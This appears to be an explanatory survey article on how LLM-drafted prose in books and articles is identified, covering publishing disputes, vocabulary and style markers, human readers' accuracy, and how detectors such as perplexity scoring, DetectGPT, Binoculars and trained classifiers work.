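# Detecting LLM-drafted prose in books and articles: how reliable the signals are and what must be disclosed

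## What counts as LLM-drafted prose, and what is a detector asked to find?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, trained on very large collections of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. On request, they can write a paragraph, an article or a chapter of a novel in prose that many readers cannot easily tell from a person's. Publishers, prize juries, journals and teachers therefore want to know how the texts they receive were written. Some look for telltale habits in the wording. Others use a detector, which is software that estimates from the finished text alone whether an LLM wrote it.

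LLM-drafted prose is text whose sentences a language model composed first, whether or not a person revised them later. AI-edited prose is text that a person composed and a language model then reworded. Disputes over AI use tend to confuse the two, and they can decide what happens to a book. Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026) reported that the Goncourt, France's top literary prize, and several other prizes dropped *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, in autumn 2026 after accusations that he had used AI.

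### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating these steps produces writing of any length, from a text message to a novel. Many current models generate working notes before the answer, also one token at a time.

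Suppose the text so far reads "She opened the door and stepped into the" and, for simplicity, only four next words are possible: "hallway" with probability 0.40, "room" with 0.30, "street" with 0.20 and "orchard" with 0.10. If the software sampled strictly according to these probabilities, it would choose "orchard" one time in ten, about as often as the model estimates human writers would use it there. The wording would then be roughly as varied as the writing the model learned from.

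In practice, several things favour the more likely words. One is a setting called temperature, or T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared before rescaling, which gives the four words probabilities of about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Over forty such choices, "orchard" would appear about four times at T = 1 and about once at T = 0.5. Many systems also discard the least likely candidates before drawing a word. After the first round of training on general text, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer, which narrows the range of phrasing further.

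How likely a model is to write a given word depends on the prompt. Asking for a ship's log by a bad-tempered cook, for example, changes the probability of every word that follows. For this reason, Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that detectors usually look for only a subset of what models can write, probably the text produced by the most common and direct prompts.

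### From research help to a whole novel

Writers use LLMs at every stage of a book, and the share of the final wording that comes from an LLM ranges from none to nearly all.

Philippe Jaenada's long novel *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel* is close to the "none" end. The day after it won the 2026 Goncourt, Jaenada said on French radio that he had used ChatGPT for technical research, which leaves no machine-written sentences on the page. But he had also included one sentence written entirely by ChatGPT, to play with the reader, and had told only the Goncourt jury about it. Two days later, according to RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026), he was calling it a half-sentence. By the strict definition the novel contains LLM-drafted prose, though hardly anyone would describe it that way.

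Grammar correction changes a little more of the text. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Las Vergnas (2026), an emeritus professor at Université Paris Nanterre, describes how he wrote his own article on detectors. Near the end of the work, he rewrote the whole piece himself and then asked GPT-6.1 to correct the syntax.

A model can also reword whole sentences while keeping their content, which produces AI-edited prose. Las Vergnas tried this on a 980-word academic passage by another researcher. Revision with GPT, along with some additions, brought it to 1,413 words. An increase of more than 400 words goes beyond rewording, and a writer can easily move from editing to drafting without noticing.

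Drafting with later revision by a person is harder to observe, because writers seldom keep a record of it. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) asked 99 people to write short pieces in an editor that logged every change. For most of the pieces, participants could have a model continue the text from a chosen point or revise a selected passage, and they could accept or reject the result. About half of the tokens in the collected texts came from a model. The average text was 459 words long and switched between human and machine wording about 23 times, or roughly once every 20 words.

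At the far end, a model drafts the whole book. A South African writer who uses the pseudonym Coral Hart has published more than 370 titles since February 2025, many of them romances. In The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she explains that she supplies the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and that her system can then draft a book in one sequence. Further passes with AI repair the plot and continuity. A human proofreader then removes remaining "AI tells" and does some rewriting.

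A page of clean, conventional prose, with no record of how it was written, could have been produced in several ways. Hart's system could have drafted it and her proofreader touched it up. A novelist could have written it by hand and had a model smooth the sentences. It could contain two hundred words by a person and two hundred by a model, in alternating scraps. Or someone could have written it without help in a genre with strict conventions. Las Vergnas makes this last point about scientific articles, where researchers revise towards a codified norm and models trained on their articles produce text that fits the same norm.

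### Resemblance, origin and permission

The usual description of a detector's job leaves all this out. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats detection as a yes-or-no classification of whether an LLM generated a text, and defines LLM-generated text as "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent content generated by LLMs". Geng and Poibeau object that such broad definitions cover paraphrase, translation and long text from a simple prompt alike. They add that the definition concerns how a text was produced, while anyone checking it has only the text, and human and machine writing overlap considerably.

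Asking whether a text is LLM-drafted can mean asking whether it resembles what models write, whether a model produced it, or whether the author broke a rule. These questions can have different answers for the same page.

How a text reads doesn't always show who wrote it. A person can write formulaic prose that looks like a model's, and a model can return a stock phrase or a passage from its training data that is, word for word, human writing. Dycke and colleagues describe a family of detection methods that consider only what a text resembles. One version lists every pair of neighbouring words in a collection of human writing, then counts a stretch of new text as human if all its word pairs are on the list, regardless of who wrote it.

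The origin of a text is a matter of fact, at least in principle. Dycke and colleagues label each token as human, AI or mixed, and store the prompt behind every machine contribution. They call this record the text's genesis and treat it as factual, separate from any judgement about what a writer ought to do.

Whether machine-written text is permitted depends on the rule applied, even when it is clear who wrote what. Dycke and colleagues wrote two sets of rules modelled on university exam policies and applied both to the same texts. The content rules prohibit machine-written sentences that answer the question directly or carry a key idea. The intent rules permit a machine-written sentence only if the writer had asked for language polishing. A student who jots down her main argument and has a model polish it until most of the words are the model's breaks the content rules but not the intent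 rules. If she instead asks the model to continue her paragraph and gets a harmless linking sentence, she breaks only the intent rules.

A policy against AI-written documents also needs to set the minimum share of machine-written words at which it applies, and many policies don't. If a model wrote 30% of a report, the report counts as AI-written under a 10% cut-off and as human-written under a 50% cut-off. Dycke and colleagues consider any cut-off in that range plausible. Book and journal publishers set their own rules, usually based on how AI was used rather than how much of the text it wrote.

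### What "X% written by AI" can mean

Las Vergnas argues that "X% by AI" has no clear meaning once people write in dialogue with a model, although commercial detectors often report a percentage that is easy to read as the share of a book a machine wrote. He imagines two researchers who arrive at the same argument. One has a model construct it and accepts it without examination. The other, more careful, develops it through a long exchange with the model, testing it along the way. Both then ask the model to put the argument into words and receive identical text. Any score computed from that text must be the same for both, however finely the detector divides it up. The careful researcher's contribution also can't be counted in sentences, because it shaped all of them.

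Pangram, a commercial detector, gave Las Vergnas's version of his own article a score of 10% AI. The score rose to 23% after he adopted four improvements that the model had suggested, then fell to 17% after some final typographical corrections. He does not present these scores as a measure of the detector's accuracy, since they come from one product and a few texts that he chose himself.

The two researchers are a good argument against using a score to judge intellectual work, but a weaker one against detection itself, because in both cases the model composed the sentences. Both texts are LLM-drafted prose, and a detector that flagged them would be right about their origin. Las Vergnas accepts something close to this. He grants that detectors have their uses and that evidence of high accuracy is compatible with his position. His objection is strongest for mixed writing. The percentage of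 a text that counts as AI depends on whether one measures words, sentences or ideas, and on how one classifies a sentence that a model wrote and a person half rewrote. Without agreeing on these, two people can agree on every fact about how a chapter was written and still disagree about whether it is 20% or 60% AI.

A publisher has to decide whether to print a book even when it cannot tell exactly how the author used AI. Boréal, Orélien's Canadian publisher, announced that he had used AI and ended its relationship with him after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. Boréal also said that it could not establish exactly how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. The German publisher Rowohlt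 then cancelled its edition of the novel, saying that undisclosed use of AI undermines authorship, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

Rowohlt's reason applies whether a machine drafted one chapter or thirty, because a publisher that expects authors to declare machine drafting has to find out whether they were open about it. This answers Las Vergnas on the question of meaning, but the problem of evidence remains. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes a novelist whose agent dropped her after a UK publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram and raised suspicions. The novelist produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but the suspicion remained. Friedman explains that a writer can use AI throughout revision, so drafts do not rule it out. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used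 AI to write book*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country* and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to demonstrate it. Nothing made public so far establishes that she did use it.

### Errors, thresholds and the base rate

When a publisher uses a detector, the software scores each text, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Any threshold can produce false positives, which are human-written texts that the detector flags, and false negatives, which are AI-written texts that it fails to flag. The following table uses invented counts for a publisher that checks 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them drafted by a language model.

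| | LLM-drafted | Written by a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The base rate is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts checked, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The base rate depends on which manuscripts are checked, so it will differ between a literary agency and a self-publishing platform even if both use the same detector with the same two error rates. How far anyone should trust a single flag depends on the base rate.

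The false positive rate is the share of the 900 human-written manuscripts that the detector flags. People often misread it as the chance that a flagged author is innocent, which is a share of the 125 flagged manuscripts.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the publisher raised it, the detector might flag only 9 of the human-written manuscripts instead of 45, but miss 40 of the LLM-drafted ones instead of 20. The publisher's choice will depend on whether it worries more about accusing an honest author or printing a machine-drafted novel.

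The table also requires every manuscript to go in one of two columns. An AI-edited manuscript doesn't clearly belong in either, and the choice of column can determine whether a flag counts as correct or as a false positive. Researchers who test detectors have to make the same choice. GPTZero and Pangram, two commercial detectors, can return a "mixed" verdict, and Dycke and colleagues counted every verdict other than "human" as AI. They also examined two existing test collections of human writing that a model had polished. Both collections label all of these texts as AI, including some that, by the researchers' reconstruction, contain no tokens from a model.

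## Which features of the prose give it away, and can readers see them?

Editors and readers who suspect that a language model drafted a text look for habits ranging from the use of particular words to the way a story ends. Models learned nearly all of these habits from human writing, so people show them too. Even a habit that is far more common in machine prose can therefore be weak evidence about a single text.

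### Words that became suddenly frequent

Researchers have measured vocabulary more thoroughly than any other sign. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in the biomedical index PubMed. Their method comes from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

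The researchers estimated what share of 2024 abstracts would have contained each word if ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had changed nothing. They did this by extending a straight line through the word's shares in 2021 and 2022. They then compared the observed share with the expected share in two ways. The ratio of the two highlights rare words whose use rose sharply. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. The difference between the two highlights common words such as "potential", whose share was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

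Word use in medicine shifts every year, and it shifted a great deal during the pandemic, but the words that surged then were almost all subject words, such as "remdesivir". Among the words that surged in 2024, the researchers found 379 style words, two-thirds of them verbs, and nearly all would fit a paper on any subject.

The gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model had processed. If the share containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and language models explain the whole surplus, then models processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting groups of words raises this minimum. The share containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 points higher than expected, and the share containing at least one of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", was 13.4 points higher. The researchers averaged the two and concluded that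 models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since a model can rework an abstract without using any of these words.

The lower bound also varied by country, from about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues caution that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at deleting words that sound odd.

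Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the calculation. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in their collection of open-access biomedical papers, against an expected 33%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so models must have processed at least 17/67 of the abstracts, or about 25%. Using large groups of words and the full text of each paper, they estimated 89% for that month. This figure includes light language editing as well as drafting, so it doesn't mean that models wrote 89% of the papers.

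### Why the count cannot convict one text

Kobak and colleagues state that their method cannot identify individual abstracts. For example, "these" was expected in 33% of abstracts and appeared in 50%, so about two-thirds of the abstracts containing it would have contained it anyway. Longer word lists do no better. Holzwarth and colleagues used one fixed list to compare countries, and 92% of 2022 papers from mainly English-speaking countries already contained at least one word on it.

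A rare word seems to be stronger evidence. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from MDPI, an open-access publisher, for 80 terms associated with language models. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of the 2021 articles and 22.8% of those from 2025. If language models caused the whole increase, about 97% of the 2025 articles containing the word contain it because of a model.

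That is close to a verdict, but it depends on an assumption that is hard to defend for any one author. Some people pick up a word by reading it everywhere. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the same vocabulary rising in unscripted academic talk on podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Others have always liked the word, and if an author's papers from 2019 are full of "underscores", finding it in a new one is no evidence that a model was used. Even a correct guess that a model was used would not show whether it drafted the paper or polished a finished one.

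Researchers have not settled why models favour these words. A likely cause is that models are trained to match human raters' preferences. If raters even slightly prefer emphatic, polished wording, the trained model will use it in a great many answers, while a human author with the same taste affects only a few papers a year.

### Marker words that fade

A list of suspect words goes out of date. Thelwall and Kousha found that 30 of their 80 terms became less common between 2024 and 2025, while others kept becoming more common. The table gives the share of MDPI articles containing each word.

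| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulously | 0.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscore | 0.8% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Kosch and colleagues saw the same thing over a longer period in the papers of CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Eleven of the 17 marker words on a published list had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at more than double their earlier level by 2026. They suspect the models changed rather than the writers.

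Writers may also have begun avoiding words known as signs of LLM use. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, notes earlier findings that some of the best-known words levelled off or declined in preprints submitted after March 2024, by which time they were becoming notorious. He adds that words models underuse might be better markers. An author can search for "delve" and replace it, but adding missing words naturally is harder. Thelwall and Kousha found one candidate in "thus", as the share of articles containing it fell from 58.6% to 52.8%. Its absence is useless as evidence about a single article, since about four in ten already lacked it in 2021.

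Academic prose was also changing before authors had chatbots. In papers at the CHI conference, words began to get longer and reading ease began to fall faster around 2021 and 2022, but the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT appeared there in 2024. Kosch and colleagues think language models sped up the existing trend.

### Sentence patterns and punctuation

Among sentence patterns, readers complain most about the paired contrast ("it's not just a garden, it's a sanctuary"), the list of exactly three items, and the dash. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to tell machine-written articles from human ones and explain each decision. The best readers mentioned sentence structure in 36% of their explanations, often pointing to these contrasts and lists of three.

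The study doesn't explain the patterns it documents. One plausible cause is that a contrast or a triad makes a sentence sound emphatic and complete whatever its content, which human raters may reward. Speechwriters, advertisers and newspaper columnists use both for the same reason, and schools teach them, so a single example doesn't show that an LLM drafted the text. Readers are more likely to be reacting to how often the patterns appear, such as a contrast in every other paragraph regardless of the subject.

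Signs of AI writing can reverse quickly, as the dash did. In 2025 the readers in this experiment took dashes as a mark of human writing, and the researchers' summary of their clues describes AI text as avoiding them. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) listed heavy use of the em dash among the habits of AI text, but noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had cut its use significantly. Either rule would now misjudge text from some models, and the 2026 rule would also misjudge the writing of the many people who have always liked dashes.

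Kosch and colleagues found that sentence length varied practically as much in CHI papers from 2024–2026 as in those from 2021–2023, although nearly every other measure had changed. At the level of a whole field, this doesn't support another common belief, that machine prose has an even rhythm.

### Formatting and leftover chatbot text

Chatbots format their answers for reading on a screen. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer compiled a guidebook from their readers' clues, which include bulleted lists whose items each open with a bold heading and a colon, repetitive section headings, and a conclusion that repeats what the article has already covered. Manuals, textbooks and company reports had the same features long before 2022, and models probably learned them partly from such documents.

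Sometimes part of a chatbot's conversation with its user ends up in the text, such as a line announcing the revised chapter, an offer to make it shorter, or a remark that the information may be out of date. Models produce such lines because developers train them to converse, and the lines stay in the text when someone copies the whole reply without reading it. They are the strongest textual sign because people have almost no reason to write them except when quoting a chatbot. They prove only that chatbot output reached that spot, and they don't show who wrote the rest of the text.

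Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a public page called "Signs of AI writing", which collects patterns of wording, layout and citation with examples from real articles. They warn that the list describes tendencies, that human writers show them too because models learned from human text (including Wikipedia's), and that nobody should rely on a detector alone. In August 2025 they adopted a fast deletion procedure for articles that a model had written and no person had reviewed. It requires concrete evidence, such as sentences addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. A suspicious style can prompt an editor to look closer, but it isn't enough for this procedure.

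### Plot and character

In fiction, storytelling choices can help identify machine writing with little reference to wording. The developers of StoryScope, a system for comparing the storytelling choices of people and models, took 10,272 published short stories by human authors, had a model work out a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five language models. The resulting 51,336 machine stories and the human originals made a collection of 61,608, with an average length of about 4,750 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. To test the plot alone, the researchers dropped every question that touched on style and trained a classifier on the answers to the remaining 257. It separated human from machine stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2%, a measure that gives both groups equal weight.

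The table gives some of the largest differences, as the share of stories with each feature.

| Feature of the story | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
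| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot more often than the other models did, and Claude's stories escalated less.

The researchers did not test why models write this way. Raters who reward clear and complete answers would push a model towards stated morals and tidy endings. Human writers who follow the standard writing-class advice also convey fear through a tight chest. Fables, children's books and much genre fiction state their themes openly, and the narrator did so in half of the human stories in the study.

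Because of this overlap, any one feature is weak evidence. The largest difference in the table is in emotion conveyed through the body. The invented publisher from the previous section has 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them machine-drafted. If this feature were as common in novels as in these stories, 81 of the machine-drafted manuscripts and 342 of the human ones would have it. Fewer than one in five manuscripts with the feature would be machine-drafted. The classifier does well because it combines hundreds of answers.

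Plot features still help identify LLM-written stories after cosmetic editing. The researchers had Google's Gemini rewrite the clichés, purple prose and similar flaws in 278 of its own stories, and the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Wording is the better guide on unedited stories, though, where software trained on the raw text scored 99.9%.

Publishers can draw only limited conclusions from this, for two reasons. First, the human stories had already passed through editors and anthologists, while the machine stories came straight from a prompt, so selection may explain part of the difference. Second, plot features reveal who planned a story, not necessarily who worded it. The romance author Coral Hart, for example, does some of the planning herself by giving her system characters and chapter outlines. A machine-drafted novel with a human outline might look human on these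 measures, and a novel that a person wrote in her own words from a model's plot might look machine-written.

### How well readers judge

Most people cannot tell a model's prose from a person's. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarizes the older experiments. Across six of them, 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a model had written short self-descriptions, and they were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. Training raised accuracy only to about 55% on text from GPT-3, a model from 2020. With poems, readers were right only 46.6% of the time, and they rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

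Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that people who regularly use language models for writing can be much better than others at spotting machine-written articles. They used 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who never used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles in the first batch of 60 and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers who regularly used the models for writing and editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five misclassified only one of the 300 articles, which was machine-written.

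Frequent LLM use wasn't enough to make someone a reliable detector, although the paper's title suggests it is. After one of the first five recruits proved nearly perfect, the researchers invited ten more people with similar experience and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the original group. Only five passed, and only four of those then got at least 54 of the first 60 articles right. Scores on those 60 articles overstate the experts' accuracy, because the researchers used them to decide who stayed. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, and the experts' vote got only one of them wrong.

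The experts' vote also caught all 30 machine-written articles that a model had reworded sentence by sentence to disguise them. For another batch, the researchers gave o1-pro, then OpenAI's most advanced model, the guidebook of the experts' own clues and told it to avoid them. The vote caught all 30 of those too.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and the quality of quotations in 22%. Each expert relied on a different mix. Only one noticed the recurring names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude. Because readers notice different features, a vote among several is likely to be more accurate than any one reader's judgment.

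Individually, the experts were much less reliable. One caught none of the 30 articles written to evade the guidebook, because that expert mistook contractions and slang for proof of a human author. Another wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles in the same batch. In nearly a third of their explanations for false accusations, the experts cited vocabulary, typically because a human author had used a word like "crucial". Averaged over all five batches, a single expert caught about 87% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. At those rates, one expert reading the publisher's 1,000 manuscripts would flag 87 machine-drafted ones and about 50 by honest authors. Manuscripts may well be harder to judge, because every machine article in the experiment came from a 2024 model and none mixed human and machine sentences, as real drafts often do.

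### What book buyers mean by "AI-generated"

Readers who publicly accuse a book of being AI-written are seldom screened experts. In early 2026, Dibia collected 863 critical reviews, of one to three stars, for 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. He had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship, and he checked a sample by hand. Suspicion appeared in 38 reviews (4.4%). Among books about generative AI, it appeared in 13 of 37 reviews (35.1%), but those 13 reviews covered only three titles, and nine were of the same one. In the other seven categories, the share ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening.

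These books may attract suspicion because more of them are machine-drafted, or because their subject makes readers think of AI. Dibia cannot tell which, because nobody knows which of the books contain AI text, and he makes no claim about any of them. He did find that the subject matters even among reviewers with the same complaint. Of those who strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% if it was on a non-technical subject.

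Many reviewers use the accusation as an insult. Of the 36 reviews that Dibia could classify by evidence, seven gave none, and most of the rest cited flat prose, thin content or poor writing. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, while the experts in the article experiment took flawless grammar as one.

A smaller group of reviewers cited things that someone else could check, such as an author who did not seem to exist, photographs of the wrong plants, and a colouring-book figure with leaves growing out of its head. Eight books drew accusations from two or more reviewers, who cited evidence of this kind for four of them. Dibia suggests that a retailer should act only when several reviewers agree and their evidence is concrete. On his data, this rule would have picked out two gardening books and the two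 most-accused books on generative AI.

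## How do automatic detectors reach a verdict?

Detectors either run the text through a language model to calculate how probable its wording is, or use a classifier, a neural network trained on large sets of labelled examples to tell human from AI text. Both methods produce a number, which the detector compares with a threshold to reach a verdict. Pangram and GPTZero both use classifiers today, although GPTZero began with the first method and people still often explain it that way.

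### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model can calculate next-token probabilities for an existing text as well as for one it is writing. The detector feeds the text to the model and records, at each position, the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next.

Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the formula is:

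perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The software multiplies the probabilities, divides 1 by the product and takes the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. The table shows this calculation for two invented texts of four tokens each.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | 1 ÷ product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable text | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 | 2.8 |
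| Surprising text | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 16,000 | 11.2 |

A perplexity of 2.8 means that each token was, on average, about as predictable as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The second text has a much higher perplexity mainly because of one word. If its second token had a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.01, the text's perplexity would drop from 11.2 to 5.0. In a text of several hundred tokens, a single unlikely word affects perplexity far less.

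Because models mostly generate likely words, their output tends to have low perplexity. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a chosen value.

The first version of GPTZero, which the Princeton student Edward Tian released in January 2023, added a second measure, burstiness. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes it as the variation of perplexity across a text. Suppose the four sentences of one paragraph have perplexities of 20, 22, 19 and 21, and another's have 8, 45, 12 and 17. Both paragraphs average 20.5, but the second is much burstier. The idea was that people mix plain sentences with strange ones, while models write sentences of similar perplexity.

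GPTZero no longer relies on perplexity and burstiness. The company's own paper, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes a trained classifier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three detectors in June 2026, still described GPTZero as using the older method.

### Comparing the wording with its alternatives

Perplexity alone is a poor guide because it depends heavily on the prompt, which the detector doesn't have. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Anyone who knows the request would expect both words in the answer, but without it, a text about capybaras and astrophysics looks highly improbable. The open model they used for scoring gave the answer a higher perplexity than the average human text.

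Later methods therefore compare the wording with other wordings that could have appeared in the same place. DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, introduced, does this by rewriting the passage slightly, many times over:

1. The software blanks out random two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are missing.
2. A second, general-purpose language model fills the gaps. Repeating this gives about 100 slightly different versions.
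3. The scoring model calculates the log probability of the original and of every version. (This is the logarithm of all the token probabilities multiplied together, so a less probable text has a more negative value.)
4. The software subtracts the versions' average from the original's value and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ from one another.

If the original text has a log probability of −200 and its altered versions average −212 with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 12/5, or 2.4. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text, because a model picks likely words and most changes make its text less probable. Changes to a person's text can raise or lower the probability.

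Scoring 100 versions of every passage takes a lot of computing. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the original passage and compares each token with the alternatives at that position. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.40 for "hallway", 0.30 for "room", 0.20 for "street" and 0.10 for "orchard". A word drawn at random with those probabilities has an average log probability of −1.28. "Hallway", at −0.92, is above the average, and "orchard", at −2.30, is well below it. The software adds up each token's difference from the average for its position, then divides the total by the amount it would normally vary by chance.

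Over 100 such choices, a writer who used each word exactly as often as the model predicts would score 0. A model running at a temperature of 0.5 would choose "hallway" more often and score about 3.3 on average. These invented scores are close to those reported in *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which were typically around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text. The model's text would also score about 0 if the software drew words strictly according to the model's probabilities, without lowering the temperature or discarding candidates. In one comparison, Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours.

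Both methods work best when the detector can use the model that wrote the text. Usually nobody knows which model that was, or its provider doesn't publish the full list of probabilities, so the detector uses another model and relies on the similarity between language models. *Glimpse* (2024) partly addresses this by estimating the missing probabilities from the few that a provider reveals. After the word "President", those might be 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald".

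Binoculars, the method that Hans and colleagues propose, uses two closely related models. The first gives the perplexity of the text. The software then takes the other model's predictions at each position and calculates how surprising they are on average, which the researchers call cross-perplexity. This serves as an estimate of how surprising a machine's own continuation would be at that point. The score is a ratio:

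Binoculars score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

The capybara text had a high log perplexity of 2.20, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, so its cross-perplexity must have been higher still, at about 3.0 on the same scale. The wording was less surprising than a machine's would typically be on such a strange subject. Human texts score about 1 on average, and Binoculars correctly flagged the passage because its score fell below the researchers' threshold of 0.901.

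*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) describes another method that needs no labelled examples. It scores text with a reward measure derived from existing language models of the same family, and it outperformed Binoculars on a standard collection of test texts.

### Why famous and formulaic texts look machine-made

Scores based on word probabilities can misclassify famous texts as machine-written. The US Constitution appears so often in language models' training data that they can nearly recite it, so they assign each next word a high probability. Hans and colleagues gave it a Binoculars score of 0.76, well inside the machine range. Three of the 11 famous texts they tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. Emi and Spero report the same problem with the Declaration of Independence.

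This can also happen with texts that aren't famous. Contract clauses, recipes and the opening lines of scientific abstracts repeat wording that thousands of people have used before, so the next word is easy to predict even if that particular text wasn't in the model's training data. Simple, common vocabulary has a similar effect, so people writing in a second language have reason to worry about these scores.

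Hans and colleagues interpret the score as an estimate of how likely it is that a language model similar to the ones doing the scoring could have produced the text. On that reading, the Constitution's low score correctly indicates that it resembles such a model's output, and the error is to conclude that a model wrote it. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, more "human" than human writing, because no model would be likely to produce them.

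### How developers train a classifier

A trained classifier starts from the same type of neural network as a language model. Developers show it a text labelled "human" or "AI", the network outputs a score, and the training software adjusts the network slightly to move the score towards the correct label. After a great many adjustments, the network separates human texts from AI texts well, but nobody has given it a list of rules, and it doesn't produce reasons for its decisions.

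The fullest descriptions of the two leading products come from the companies that sell them. Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram Labs, describe its detector in a technical report, and Adam and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at GPTZero, describe GPTZero's in a paper. GPTZero keeps its network design and some of its training settings secret.

The training examples have to differ only in who wrote them, or the network will learn some other difference. Adam and colleagues describe a public collection of scientific papers in which the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal capitals and spacing. A network trained on it could score almost perfectly by checking for capital letters.

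Pangram pairs each human text with an AI-written counterpart, which Emi and Spero call a synthetic mirror. For a 120-word, three-star restaurant review, the developers ask a language model for a three-star review of the same restaurant at about the same length. For an essay, they have the model suggest a title for it and then write a new essay with that title. Sometimes they supply the original's opening sentences so that the model continues in a similar style. They also remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the network could otherwise learn to rely on those alone.

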